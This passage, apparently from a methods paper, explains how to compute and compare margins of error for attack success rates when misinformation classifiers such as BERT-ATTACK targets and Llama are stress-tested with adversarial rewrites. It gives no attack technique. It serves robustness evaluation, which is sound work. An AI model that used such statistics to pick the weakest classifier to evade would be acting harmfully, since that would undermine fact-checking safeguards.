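The first row matches Aldahoul and Zaki's multiple-choice test. The second has about as many items as one of BODEGA's tasks, and the third has about as many as there are non-credible sentences in BODEGA's propaganda task. An evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the margin.

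The n in the formula is the denominator of the ASR, which can be much smaller than the test set. Llama's fake-to-real rate of 45% on neutral PolitiFact rewrites, for example, comes from only 22 articles, so its margin is about 21 points.

The formula fails when an attack never succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. A common approximation then puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3/n. BERT-ATTACK succeeded 0 times out of 400 on news articles, so its true rate under the same query limit could be as high as about 0.75%.

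The margin of error for the difference between two ASRs is larger than the margin for either one. Two ASRs near 50%, each from a separate set of 400 items, must differ by about 7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 122 items each, they must differ by about 13 points.

Testing both classifiers on the same items can make their ASRs much easier to compare. Suppose an attack gets 200 of 400 false claims past one classifier and 180 past the other, for ASRs of 50% and 45%. If the second classifier caught 20 claims that got past the first, and the first caught none that got past the second, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 2 points, so the second is almost certainly more robust to this attack. But if 110 claims got past only the first and 90 got past only the second, the margin is about 7 points and the difference could easily be due to chance. The ASRs are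 the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each item to know which case applies.

Several rewrites of the same claim don't count as independent items if they tend to succeed or fail together. An evaluator who rewrites each of 100 claims in 20 ways has 2,000 attacks, and for an ASR of 50% the formula gives a margin of about 2 points. If all 20 rewrites of a claim always had the same result, there would be only 100 independent items and the margin would be about 10 points. Most test sets will fall in between, and adding new claims will usually reduce the margin more than adding more rewrites of the old ones.
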